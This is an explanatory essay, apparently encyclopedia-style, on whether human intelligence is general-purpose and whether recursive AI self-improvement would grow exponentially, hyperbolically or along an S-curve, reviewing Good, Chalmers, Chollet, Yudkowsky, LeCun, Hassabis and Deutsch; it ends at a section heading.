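# Whether human intelligence is general-purpose, and whether recursive self-improvement would be exponential or sigmoidal

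## The two questions and the terms they use

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, which then contribute more. The term covers both laboratories where people still do nearly all of the research and hypothetical ones where they do none. The older term "intelligence explosion", from the 1960s, refers to the rapid, escalating growth in machine intelligence that this process might cause.

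Whether to expect one depends on two questions. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers argue over whether human thought is a general-purpose problem-solver or a collection of specialised abilities fitted to human bodies and the human past. Economists and computer scientists argue over how capability would grow once AI systems improved their successors: in a straight line, exponentially, faster than exponentially, or along an S-shaped curve that flattens out at a ceiling. Forecasts of advanced AI tend to conflate the two questions, as did the argument that started the subject.

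### Good's argument

The idea comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" as soon as people could set a machine to work designing a better one. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), usually dating it 1965, its copyright year. The argument in that version has four steps.

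1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

A machine that is better than people at designing machines could not obviously design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing reasoning in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is better at design than people are, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough, and he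 thought it more likely than not that one would arrive within the twentieth century.

The argument depends on two premises. The first is that intelligence is a single ability that engineers can improve. Good defined his machine by the activities at which it beats everyone, not by a single ability. But the loop improves one activity, machine design, while the conclusion covers all of them, so gains in design have to bring gains in everything else. A single general ability behind all the activities would guarantee that. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of the whole idea, accordingly reads Good as assuming a clear concept of general intelligence that applies to machines as well as people. Chalmers, who is more sympathetic, grants that talk of a machine smarter than people makes no sense unless intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, though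 he also worked out a version of the argument without that assumption.

The other premise is that each improvement makes the next one easy enough. Good supported it with a guess about costs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he took the main problem to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but a baby Newton would cost only a "small percentage" more than that. In the later paper, he thought that double the cost of a human-level machine would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. He considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, but he bet against the ceiling.

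Chalmers called the premise the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regarded it as perhaps the most promising target for an opponent, and gave an example in which it fails. A 10 per cent gain in one generation yields only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is still better than its designer, as Good said, but the total gain over infinitely many generations is only about 21 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the quantity at issue the return on cognitive reinvestment. He described an "intelligence fizzle" where the returns die away, a "combustion" where growth stays roughly exponential, as the world economy's has, and an "explosion" where the returns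 are far larger.

The debate still roughly follows the form of a 2017 exchange between François Chollet and Yudkowsky. Chollet, who created the Keras software library for deep learning, attacked both premises in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialised to particular problems and surroundings, and that self-improving systems meet bottlenecks that keep their progress linear or sigmoidal. He used the first claim to support the second, reasoning that if intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, nobody can raise it without limit by tuning the brain alone. Yudkowsky answered point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He granted that people are not equipped for every conceivable problem, but held that they are equipped for a far wider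 range than an octopus is. On bottlenecks, he cited the exponential growth of the world economy as a plain counterexample. He also granted that physics will eventually stop the growth of any mind, but denied that a distant limit offers much comfort.

### Three meanings of "general"

In 2017, Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about the meaning of "general intelligence". Chollet argued that it does not exist, citing a theorem about all possible problems. His argument holds against universal intelligence, which would do well on every possible problem, including problems with no pattern. No physical system has universal intelligence. Yudkowsky did not dispute this, but he denied that it mattered to the debate.

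Good's argument requires breadth in practice, meaning the ability to learn and solve a very wide range of real-world problems. Such breadth comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky illustrated in the MIRI reply with rules for predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula that estimates a coin's bias from the tosses so far, does about as well after a couple of hundred tosses and also works for coins with any other bias. But if a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails for ever, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads and never improves, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts almost every toss. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal too demanding for any real computer to run, is broader still and learns any sequence that a short program can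 generate. Even so, it is not universal, since it would do slightly worse than blind guessing in a world whose sequences avoided patterns. Yudkowsky described human intelligence on this scale as "very, very broad in a pragmatic sense".

Psychologists who study mental tests use "general" in another sense. Their g factor is the common statistical factor behind the positive correlations between people's scores on different tests. Because g is calculated from differences between people, it cannot measure how broad human ability is. If everyone could learn chemistry equally well, that ability would not affect the correlations. A species with only narrow skills could still show a strong g if, say, childhood nutrition raised or lowered all those skills together. Chalmers notes that many researchers accept g while others dispute it, and that correlations found among humans need not hold among artificial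 systems. A strong g is therefore weak evidence for the kind of generality that Good assumed, and doubts about g would do little to weaken his argument.

### The growth curves

Most models of self-improvement start from one differential equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to economics. Let A be some measure of AI capability and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. Then

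dA/dt = kA^r

where k sets the pace and r sets how strongly a better system speeds up further improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), and the different curves follow from what that rate does as A rises. With r = 0, A gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth, and the percentage rate falls steadily. With r = 1 the percentage rate is constant and so is the doubling time: this is exponential growth. Values in between give curves that outrun a straight line but fall behind an exponential; r = 1/2, for instance, gives a quadratic. With r above 1 the percentage rate climbs as A climbs, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

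Logistic growth needs an extra term for the ceiling, K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. Absolute growth is fastest when A reaches half of K, then slows, and A levels off just under K. The graph of A against time is S-shaped, which is why the curve is called sigmoidal.

An example shows how far these curves diverge from a common start. Each begins at A = 1 and initially grows at the rate of an exponential that doubles every year, so k is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The logistic has a ceiling of 1,000, which lowers its starting rate by a negligible 0.1%, and the hyperbola has an r of 2.

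| Curve | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (r = 0) | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| Exponential (r = 1) | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | 2.0 | 31 | 506 | 970 |
| Hyperbolic (r = 2) | 3.3 | infinite after 1.44 years | – | – |

For the hyperbola, the solution is A = 1/(1 − kt), which goes to infinity at t = 1/k, or about 1.44 years. The first doubling takes 0.72 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The date is very sensitive to r, and at r = 1.1 it moves out to 14.4 years. The exponential and the logistic are only 3 per cent apart after five years, so an observer with a slightly noisy instrument could not tell which was under way.

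Super-exponential growth is any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Singular growth is super-exponential growth that also reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. Under dA/dt = kA^r, super-exponential growth is always singular, but Ord shows that under other equations it need not be. For example, monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 is super-exponential, but it would not reach infinity at any finite date if the pattern continued.

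"Accelerating" is more ambiguous. An exponential accelerates in absolute terms, because it adds more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate stays constant, and Thorstad points out that growth rates usually mean percentages. The shape of a curve also doesn't determine its speed. On Thorstad's figures, intelligence growing exponentially at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which is too slow to call an explosion. Ord observes that if AI made research run ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. In a note to the 1962 paper, Good defined "explosive" in terms of speed, as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and several of the curves in the table fit that definition.

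The shape of growth can even depend on the scale of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is the logarithm of an underlying strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured by that strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord finds no agreement on which scale is the natural one for chess, let alone for intelligence. Saying that AI progress is linear or exponential therefore means little without naming the measure. Singular growth is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

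No serious author expects intelligence to become infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes the infinite values in the hyperbolic models, and people who use these models expect them to fail before the date when the curve becomes infinite. He allows that some measures can become infinite without anything impossible happening, such as the average time between a system's errors if it stops making them. Chalmers accepts that physical law rules out unlimited growth in speed and intelligence, and he uses "singularity" for Good's loop whether or not anything in it becomes infinite. Nearly everyone therefore expects growth to level off eventually, but they disagree about how far it will go before it slows, how fast it will be, and what shape the curve will take.

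Ord notes that hyperbolic growth could last only a short time and still cover a huge range of capability, because so much of a hyperbola's rise comes at the end. Thorstad answers that advocates have to establish that growth would stay hyperbolic over that range, and that past growth cannot establish this. World population rose fast enough, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, that a well-known 1960 model projected it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by the end of the century.

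## The case that human intelligence is specialised

In his 2017 essay, Chollet used three cases to argue that intelligence is specialised: a human brain in an octopus's body, children raised without human culture, and people with very high IQs. He offered them as evidence against the picture of intelligence as a "brain in jar".

### Bodies, upbringing and IQ

Chollet asked what would happen to a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use eight legs or survive more than a few days. A human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and he argued that it needs these expectations before it can control any body.

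In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky did not claim to know whether the motor cortex, the region of the brain that controls movement, would be unable to learn an unfamiliar body or would only start with a strong bias towards the usual one and need more time. He thought the answer would matter little, because people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate practice, just as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which none of their distant ancestors did. The thought experiment makes it plausible that evolution fitted part of the brain to one kind of body, but it is much weaker evidence about reasoning, which people use to get round the limits of their bodies.

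Chollet next cited children who grow up without human culture. He conceded that the evidence is scarce, but described children raised in the wild as effectively animals, unable to acquire language or human behaviour when they return to society. Yudkowsky compared this to sight. The visual cortex develops badly if a child sees nothing, yet much of its structure is inherited and specialised for vision. Light and human company were both always present as humans evolved, so the brain could evolve to depend on them. A child's need for culture therefore doesn't show how much of intelligence comes from culture, or whether a designed mind would need the same upbringing. Feral children have usually suffered neglect as well, so their difficulties have several possible causes. Ordinary children also learn the language and skills of whichever society raises them, which fits a general learning ability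 at least as well as a specialised one.

Chollet's argument from IQ is that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". If the brain alone determined what a person could solve, people with extreme IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought hopeless, and in practice they don't. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, with no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words, would have had little to apply the gift to. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains great influence, and cited William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who ended up in obscurity. But he thought that a large enough and fast enough simulated population of average people would still speed up science.

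Yudkowsky's reply began with the obvious exceptions (Newton, Einstein, von Neumann) and went on to genetics. Suppose a complex mental ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the individual genes strongly. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and the cleverest people have much the same mental machinery as everyone else. Their record is little evidence about minds with different machinery, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket was no evidence about whether humans would. This argument blocks the inference from human limits to limits on all minds, but it does not establish that a mind far outside the human range would gain power in proportion to its intelligence.

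Chollet concluded that intelligence depends on how brain, body and culture work together, and that most of it is external to the brain, in books, tools and institutions. If so, improving the brain alone would do little, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt does little for a factory's output. Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience before it can handle a particular problem, but he saw no reason why it should need three decades of experience rather than three days. How much experience a self-improving system needs determines whether its dependence on an environment would hold it back or barely slow it, and none of Chollet's three cases measures that amount.

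### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) put forward a formal definition. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. Leaving out the weights he attached to different tasks and levels of skill, the measure is an average, over all the tasks in the scope, of

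generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The numerator is large when the situations a system has to handle differ greatly from those it learned from. The denominator measures the built-in knowledge and experience the system had to work with. Chollet included it because engineers can increase a system's skill by supplying more of either. A chess program may play superbly because programmers wrote centuries of opening theory into it, or because it has played millions of games, but neither shows how well it would cope with an unfamiliar game.

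Under this definition, a system can be intelligent only over some scope of tasks, and Chollet called human cognition general only "in a limited sense". He compared it to physical fitness. The human body evolved for a few kinds of terrain and is adaptable enough to swim the English Channel or play the piano, but it would die in nearly all of the universe. Likewise, the mind can do linear algebra, which our ancestors never needed, but it cannot do most conceivable tasks. One of his examples was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points. People can find near-optimal routes through a small number of points by eye, perhaps because the task resembles navigation. When they try to find the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule of always moving to the farthest remaining point.

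This claim is milder than the one in the 2017 essay, that general intelligence does not exist. An ability that extends well beyond the problems it evolved for is close to what Yudkowsky had called broad "in a pragmatic sense". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique of Chollet's efficiency measure written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces entirely to it. A machine that learned inefficiently but still became expert in every science would score poorly on Chollet's scale, yet Good's argument would still apply to it.

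Chollet's recent work treats human learning as the standard for machines to meet. The 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids. In posts quoted in *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described general intelligence as the ability to improvise in situations that neither evolution nor past experience has prepared one for. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI with roughly human breadth. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge stock of data, had "plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the very large model GPT-4.5 scored only about 10 per cent on ARC, where people score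 above 95 per cent. Chollet credited later gains to systems that adapt while they work on a problem.

His newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts systems into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that the best AI system scored below 1 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which the Foundation published in September, reported that OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7 per cent on the Foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Any advantage people had on this test in the spring has therefore shrunk quickly.

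### LeCun and the illusion of generality

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in December 2025 on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*) that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is itself highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People judge their range by the problems they can conceive of and do not notice the ones they cannot, so a narrow mind would feel general. LeCun has also used a calculation about the possible functions of signals in the optic nerve to try to show how much people miss.

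His everyday example was chess, which he said people play badly because they lack the memory and speed to search many possible continuations. He also cited Moravec's paradox: computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still cannot do what any cat can. People think calculus is hard and walking is easy because evolution equipped them for walking.

The argument from blind spots explains how people could be wrong about their own generality, but it does not show that they are wrong, since a truly general mind would also feel general. Chess is not a blind spot, because people know exactly how far they fall short of the machines that beat them, and people built those machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper about AI, argues that if intelligence is not a single linear quantity, failing at some tasks does not by itself show that a system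 lacks outstanding general intelligence. The same reasoning applies to people.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, turned this view into a proposal for the field in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They discuss two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do many different things, and the other is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both reasons are circular, because they define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write. They grant that people adapt superbly, but only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.

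They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs, but object to his calling this kind of intelligence general and to his using people as the benchmark.

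The case for specialisation rests on finite resources. A system that spends all its computing power on one task should beat a system that spreads the same power over many, and training a model on conflicting tasks can make it worse at each. The paper's example of success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the authors' slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. How much structure the problems of science and engineering share is therefore an empirical question, which a general argument from limited resources can't settle.

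Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that LeCun's position confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither, because a brain with finite memory, time and attention handles only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Like Chollet's 2017 argument, this rules out only universal intelligence, since that fraction could still include most of the problems that matter in practice.

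The definition of SAI has unresolved problems too. In the abstract, SAI exceeds people at "anything important", while the formal definition covers any task humans can do, and the authors leave "utility" for others to define. Speed of learning also has to be averaged over some list of tasks, which raises the same difficulty they find in definitions based on performance. Under the formal definition, SAI would have to be able to learn everything people can do and then do it better, which many people who use the term AGI would call general.

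### The modular mind

Goldfeder and colleagues end by describing human intelligence as "a collection of specialized capabilities shaped by constraints and selective pressures". Psychologists and philosophers have argued over a similar idea, modularity, since the 1980s. Its versions differ mainly in how much of the mind they cover.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language rely on modules, which are fast, automatic systems that each handle one kind of input and cannot consult the rest of what a person knows. He called this isolation encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor argued that reasoning, including scientific reasoning, is not modular, because a person deciding what to believe may draw on anything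 they know. A fact of botany could bear on a question in astronomy, and no encapsulated system could make use of such connections.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby extended the case for specialisation to reasoning in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) and related papers. They argued that a purely general learner could not have survived. It would have no single standard of success to learn from, because a good choice of food and a good choice of mate have nothing in common that an animal could observe. It could not learn some things at all, such as the harm from mating with close relatives, which appears as a statistical pattern across generations that no individual lives to see. It would also face too many options. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve, and an animal searching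 without guidance would starve before it had tried many of them. Cosmides and Tooby therefore compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, which can do many jobs because it has many tools, each designed for one of them.

This argument is strong against a learner that starts with nothing, but weaker against a broad learner that starts with drives, some knowledge and a bias towards noticing certain things. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out that evolution might have supplied specialised bodies of knowledge for one general-purpose reasoner to use, much as one reader uses many books.

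Later defenders of "massive" modularity, such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), kept the claim that modules make up nearly the whole mind but relaxed the definition of a module. Carruthers's modules are separate systems with separate functions, and they need not be encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense. He explained flexible thought by how the modules combine, partly through language. This version fits human inventiveness better but puts a weaker limit on what the whole mind can learn. Fodor rejected massive modularity in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He argued that something has to decide which problem goes to which module, and that whatever does so must handle a wider range of inputs than the modules it serves.

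In 2019, Chollet sided with developmental psychologists who think infants start with a small amount of "core knowledge" about objects, agents, number and space, and the ability to learn the rest. He rejected two extreme views, that the mind is a set of special-purpose programs and that it is a blank slate. He designed the ARC puzzles to require only this core knowledge, so that the scores of people and machines would depend as little as possible on prior learning.

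## The case that human intelligence is general-purpose

Some claims that human intelligence is general are much stronger than others. Yudkowsky points to the range of things people have learned to do and concludes that humans are much more general than other animals. Hassabis argues from the theory of computation that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute. The physicist David Deutsch makes the strongest claim, that people can understand anything that can be understood.

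### What people have learned to do

A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but people have gone faster and deeper in craft they designed themselves. This comparison comes from *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They add that our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Natural selection can build in only the skills that ancestors used, so human genes cannot contain instructions for skyscrapers or moon rockets. People must have learned to build them using an ability that evolved for something else.

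Yudkowsky concludes from this, in an encyclopedia-style article on the online forum LessWrong called *General intelligence*, that people have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence than chimpanzees". Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. He does not think people are perfectly general, and he cites the same contrast between walking and calculus as LeCun. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky noted that people can work on the Moon because past observations are a guide to future ones there, as they are on Earth. Human learning would fail in a universe without that regularity.

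Yudkowsky argues that humans outdo other primates at many seemingly unrelated tasks because those tasks are less unrelated than they look. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between a ship's captain and a smith. Someone who knows about the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, can see that both jobs involve correcting one's movements from moment to moment. A brain that did this better would be better at both jobs, and at fighting with a spear. If the tasks shared no such work, it would be a strange coincidence for people to outdo other primates at all of them.

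Goldfeder and colleagues would call this argument circular too, since it judges breadth by human achievements. They point out that many animals have abilities that people lack, such as echolocation. But people have built sonar, so how much the example shows depends on whether tools count. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human brains alone cannot do everything that is physically possible. Their claim is about what people can learn to bring about by any means, which is the relevant sense of generality for asking what a mind could do to the world or to its own design.

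A harder objection is that no individual built a moon rocket. The Apollo programme employed hundreds of thousands of people and drew on centuries of accumulated science, which fits Chollet's view that most human intelligence lies outside the brain. Yudkowsky replies that civilisation taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". Human minds did produce the knowledge, but it took a great many of them over thousands of years. The evidence that a single brain can learn many kinds of things is more modest. Each engineer learned a trade that none of their distant ancestors practised, and could probably have learned a different one.

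The range of human abilities is therefore good evidence that human learning extends far beyond the tasks that shaped it. How far is unclear because, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit, nobody has a formal theory of generality or a way to count and weigh the different challenges a mind might face. The mechanism is also unclear. A single general learner would explain the range, but so might the flexible combination of modules that Carruthers proposed.

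### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis conceded in his December 2025 reply to LeCun that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that generality depends on what a system's architecture could learn "given enough time and memory (and data)". According to The Decoder, he described both human brains and foundation models, the large AI models behind today's chatbots, as "approximate Turing Machines" in this sense.

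A Turing machine is an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936 to make precise what it means to compute something. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move, and which state to enter next, given the machine's current internal state and the symbol it reads. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

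Turing proved that one Turing machine can imitate all the others if its tape begins with a description of the machine it is to imitate. Programmable computers are physical approximations of this universal machine. A problem is "computable" if some Turing machine can solve it. Turing also proved that some problems are not computable, such as deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

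Turing based the device on a human clerk calculating with pencil and paper, and a clerk can follow a table of rules. A patient person who made no mistakes and never ran out of paper could therefore carry out any calculation that a computer can, including every step of running a large AI model.

"In principle" is an important qualification here. A person who performed one step a second would need about 32 years to do what a computer doing a billion steps a second does in one second. A Turing machine's tape is also endless, whereas a brain has limited memory, so strictly only the person and the paper together are universal. This kind of universality is also easy to achieve, since a 1980s home computer, which nobody would call intelligent, would have it if someone kept supplying blank disks.

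Being able to carry out a procedure is also different from being able to discover it. Hassabis wrote of "learning anything computable", which is a stronger claim than being able to compute it. If learning means working out the pattern from data, no computable learner can do it for every computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, another simple program can run the predictor and output the opposite digit each time, producing a string that the predictor gets entirely wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in the 1960s against the hope of a perfect mechanical rule for learning from experience. The argument doesn't undermine the kind of breadth Yudkowsky describes, because the patterns a learner meets in the world are not normally designed to defeat it. But a brain's resemblance to a Turing machine cannot establish that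 the brain could learn everything computable.

LeCun's side argues that efficiency is what matters. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but they think the question is beside the point because real minds are finite. With unlimited time and paper, Magnus Carlsen could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and play exactly as well as the program. By Hassabis's standard, that means people can play superhuman chess. By LeCun's standard they can't, because in a real game Carlsen has limited time and loses to the program.

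LeCun's standard is the better one for forecasting what minds will do, since every practical task has a deadline. But applied consistently, it limits all minds, not only human ones. Yudkowsky's example in *General intelligence* is a hash function, which scrambles any text into a string of fixed length. Computing the hash is easy, but if the function is secure, no mind that fits inside the physical universe could work backwards to a long random text. A trivial program that already stored the text could output it at once. Specialised systems will always beat general ones at some problems, but people can still be very general compared with anything else that exists.

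Hassabis's reply also contained a better argument. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess in the first place, along with science and the Boeing 747. This is the argument from range again, and it doesn't rely on Turing's ideas. He has proposed a similar test for AGI. In remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asks whether an AI system could invent Go, or arrive at relativity with only the information that Einstein had. A Turing machine with suitable rules can play Go, but being a Turing machine doesn't help a system invent a game worth playing. Hassabis's test therefore requires much more than the property he used to defend human generality.

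### Universal explainers

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, made his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, quotes the central passage. If people lack only speed or memory, Deutsch argues, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could replace, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and he considers believing this no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people can understand anything that can be explained.

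Deutsch applied the same reasoning to AI. He argued that systems built for a limited purpose have sometimes become universal in a single jump. An alphabet, for example, can spell words that nobody has coined yet, while a system of picture signs needs a new sign for each new word. He thinks human thought made a jump of this kind and that a true AI would have to make it too. His stated guess is that every AI would be a person and "a general-purpose explainer". If so, a machine mind could be faster than a human one and remember more, but people could understand anything it could.

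The second half of the dilemma is its weak point. If people could not understand some part of the world, another kind of mind might still understand it without anything supernatural being involved. Deutsch can rule this out only if explanation has a single level of universality and people have already reached it. Turing's theorem establishes something similar for computation, but Deutsch himself treats explaining as more than computing. He accepts that existing computers are computationally universal without supposing that they explain anything. No comparable theorem exists for explanation, and he admits that he relies on the lack of a plausible argument for further levels.

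Several people in the thread also doubt that limits on speed and memory matter as little as Deutsch assumes. One argues that limited memory restricts which theories a mind can entertain, and so amounts to a difference in kind. Deutsch's defenders reply that people can always make more memory. But storing an explanation outside the brain may not be the same as understanding it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians accept the theorem, but many complained that the proof did not show them why it was true. Another participant imagines teaching the operations of logic to a small child, who could perform every step correctly without knowing what any of it was for.

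Yudkowsky and Deutsch agree that people are far more general than chimpanzees, but disagree about whether anything could be more general than people. Yudkowsky places all humans in "one tiny little dot in the vastness of mind design space" and expects that an AI able to rewrite itself could be more general than they are. His example is programming, which people do with brain regions that evolved for seeing and hearing, while an AI could give itself machinery designed for code. Deutsch could reply that this machinery would only make the AI a faster and more accurate programmer, and that people could eventually write and understand any program it wrote.

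In the MIRI reply's example, someone from 1517 who saw the plans for an air conditioner would not recognise them as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between people and chimpanzees is similar in kind but much larger. Deutsch thinks the two cases differ completely, because a bright person from 1517 could learn the physics in a few years and a chimpanzee never could. The disagreement is about whether a superhuman mind would compare to people as a modern engineer compares to someone from 1517, or as people compare to chimpanzees.

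Nobody has evidence that settles this. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, another forum post, takes roughly Deutsch's side and doubts that a much smarter AI could solve any problem that human civilisation never will. But people could not recognise a counterexample that required a concept they were unable to form. LeCun's point about blind spots is therefore a bigger problem for Deutsch, who needs there to be none, than for Yudkowsky, who expects them. Even if Deutsch is right, minds could in practice differ enormously in speed. A mind that thought a million times as fast as a person would do a century of thinking in about 53 minutes.

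### Where the two camps agree

Much of the dispute over whether human intelligence is "general" is about what the word means. Hassabis and Yudkowsky accept that human minds have limits, and LeCun's side accepts that people adapt well. They also roughly agree on what to look for in a mind. LeCun called adaptability "the hallmark of true intelligence" at a summit in India in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise advise judging a mind's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows.

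The two camps still disagree about how much mental work different tasks have in common. *General intelligence* describes two deliberately silly extremes. One is that an AI could learn to drive blue cars but not red ones. The other is that no machine could play noughts and crosses without being able to do everything a person can. The serious questions lie between these extremes, such as how close a system that excels at mathematics or programming would be to excelling at biology or persuasion. If tasks share much of the same work, improving one ability will improve many others; otherwise, engineers will have to build each ability more or less separately, as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

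Yudkowsky argues that intuition underestimates how much mental work different tasks share, because people can see how the tasks differ but not what the brain does in common for them. He adds that learning about the brain has tended to reveal more of this shared work. But in the history of AI, some tasks have turned out to overlap less than expected. Some serious researchers expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play Go better than any human, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that they were wrong.

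## What the no-free-lunch theorem and counting arguments show

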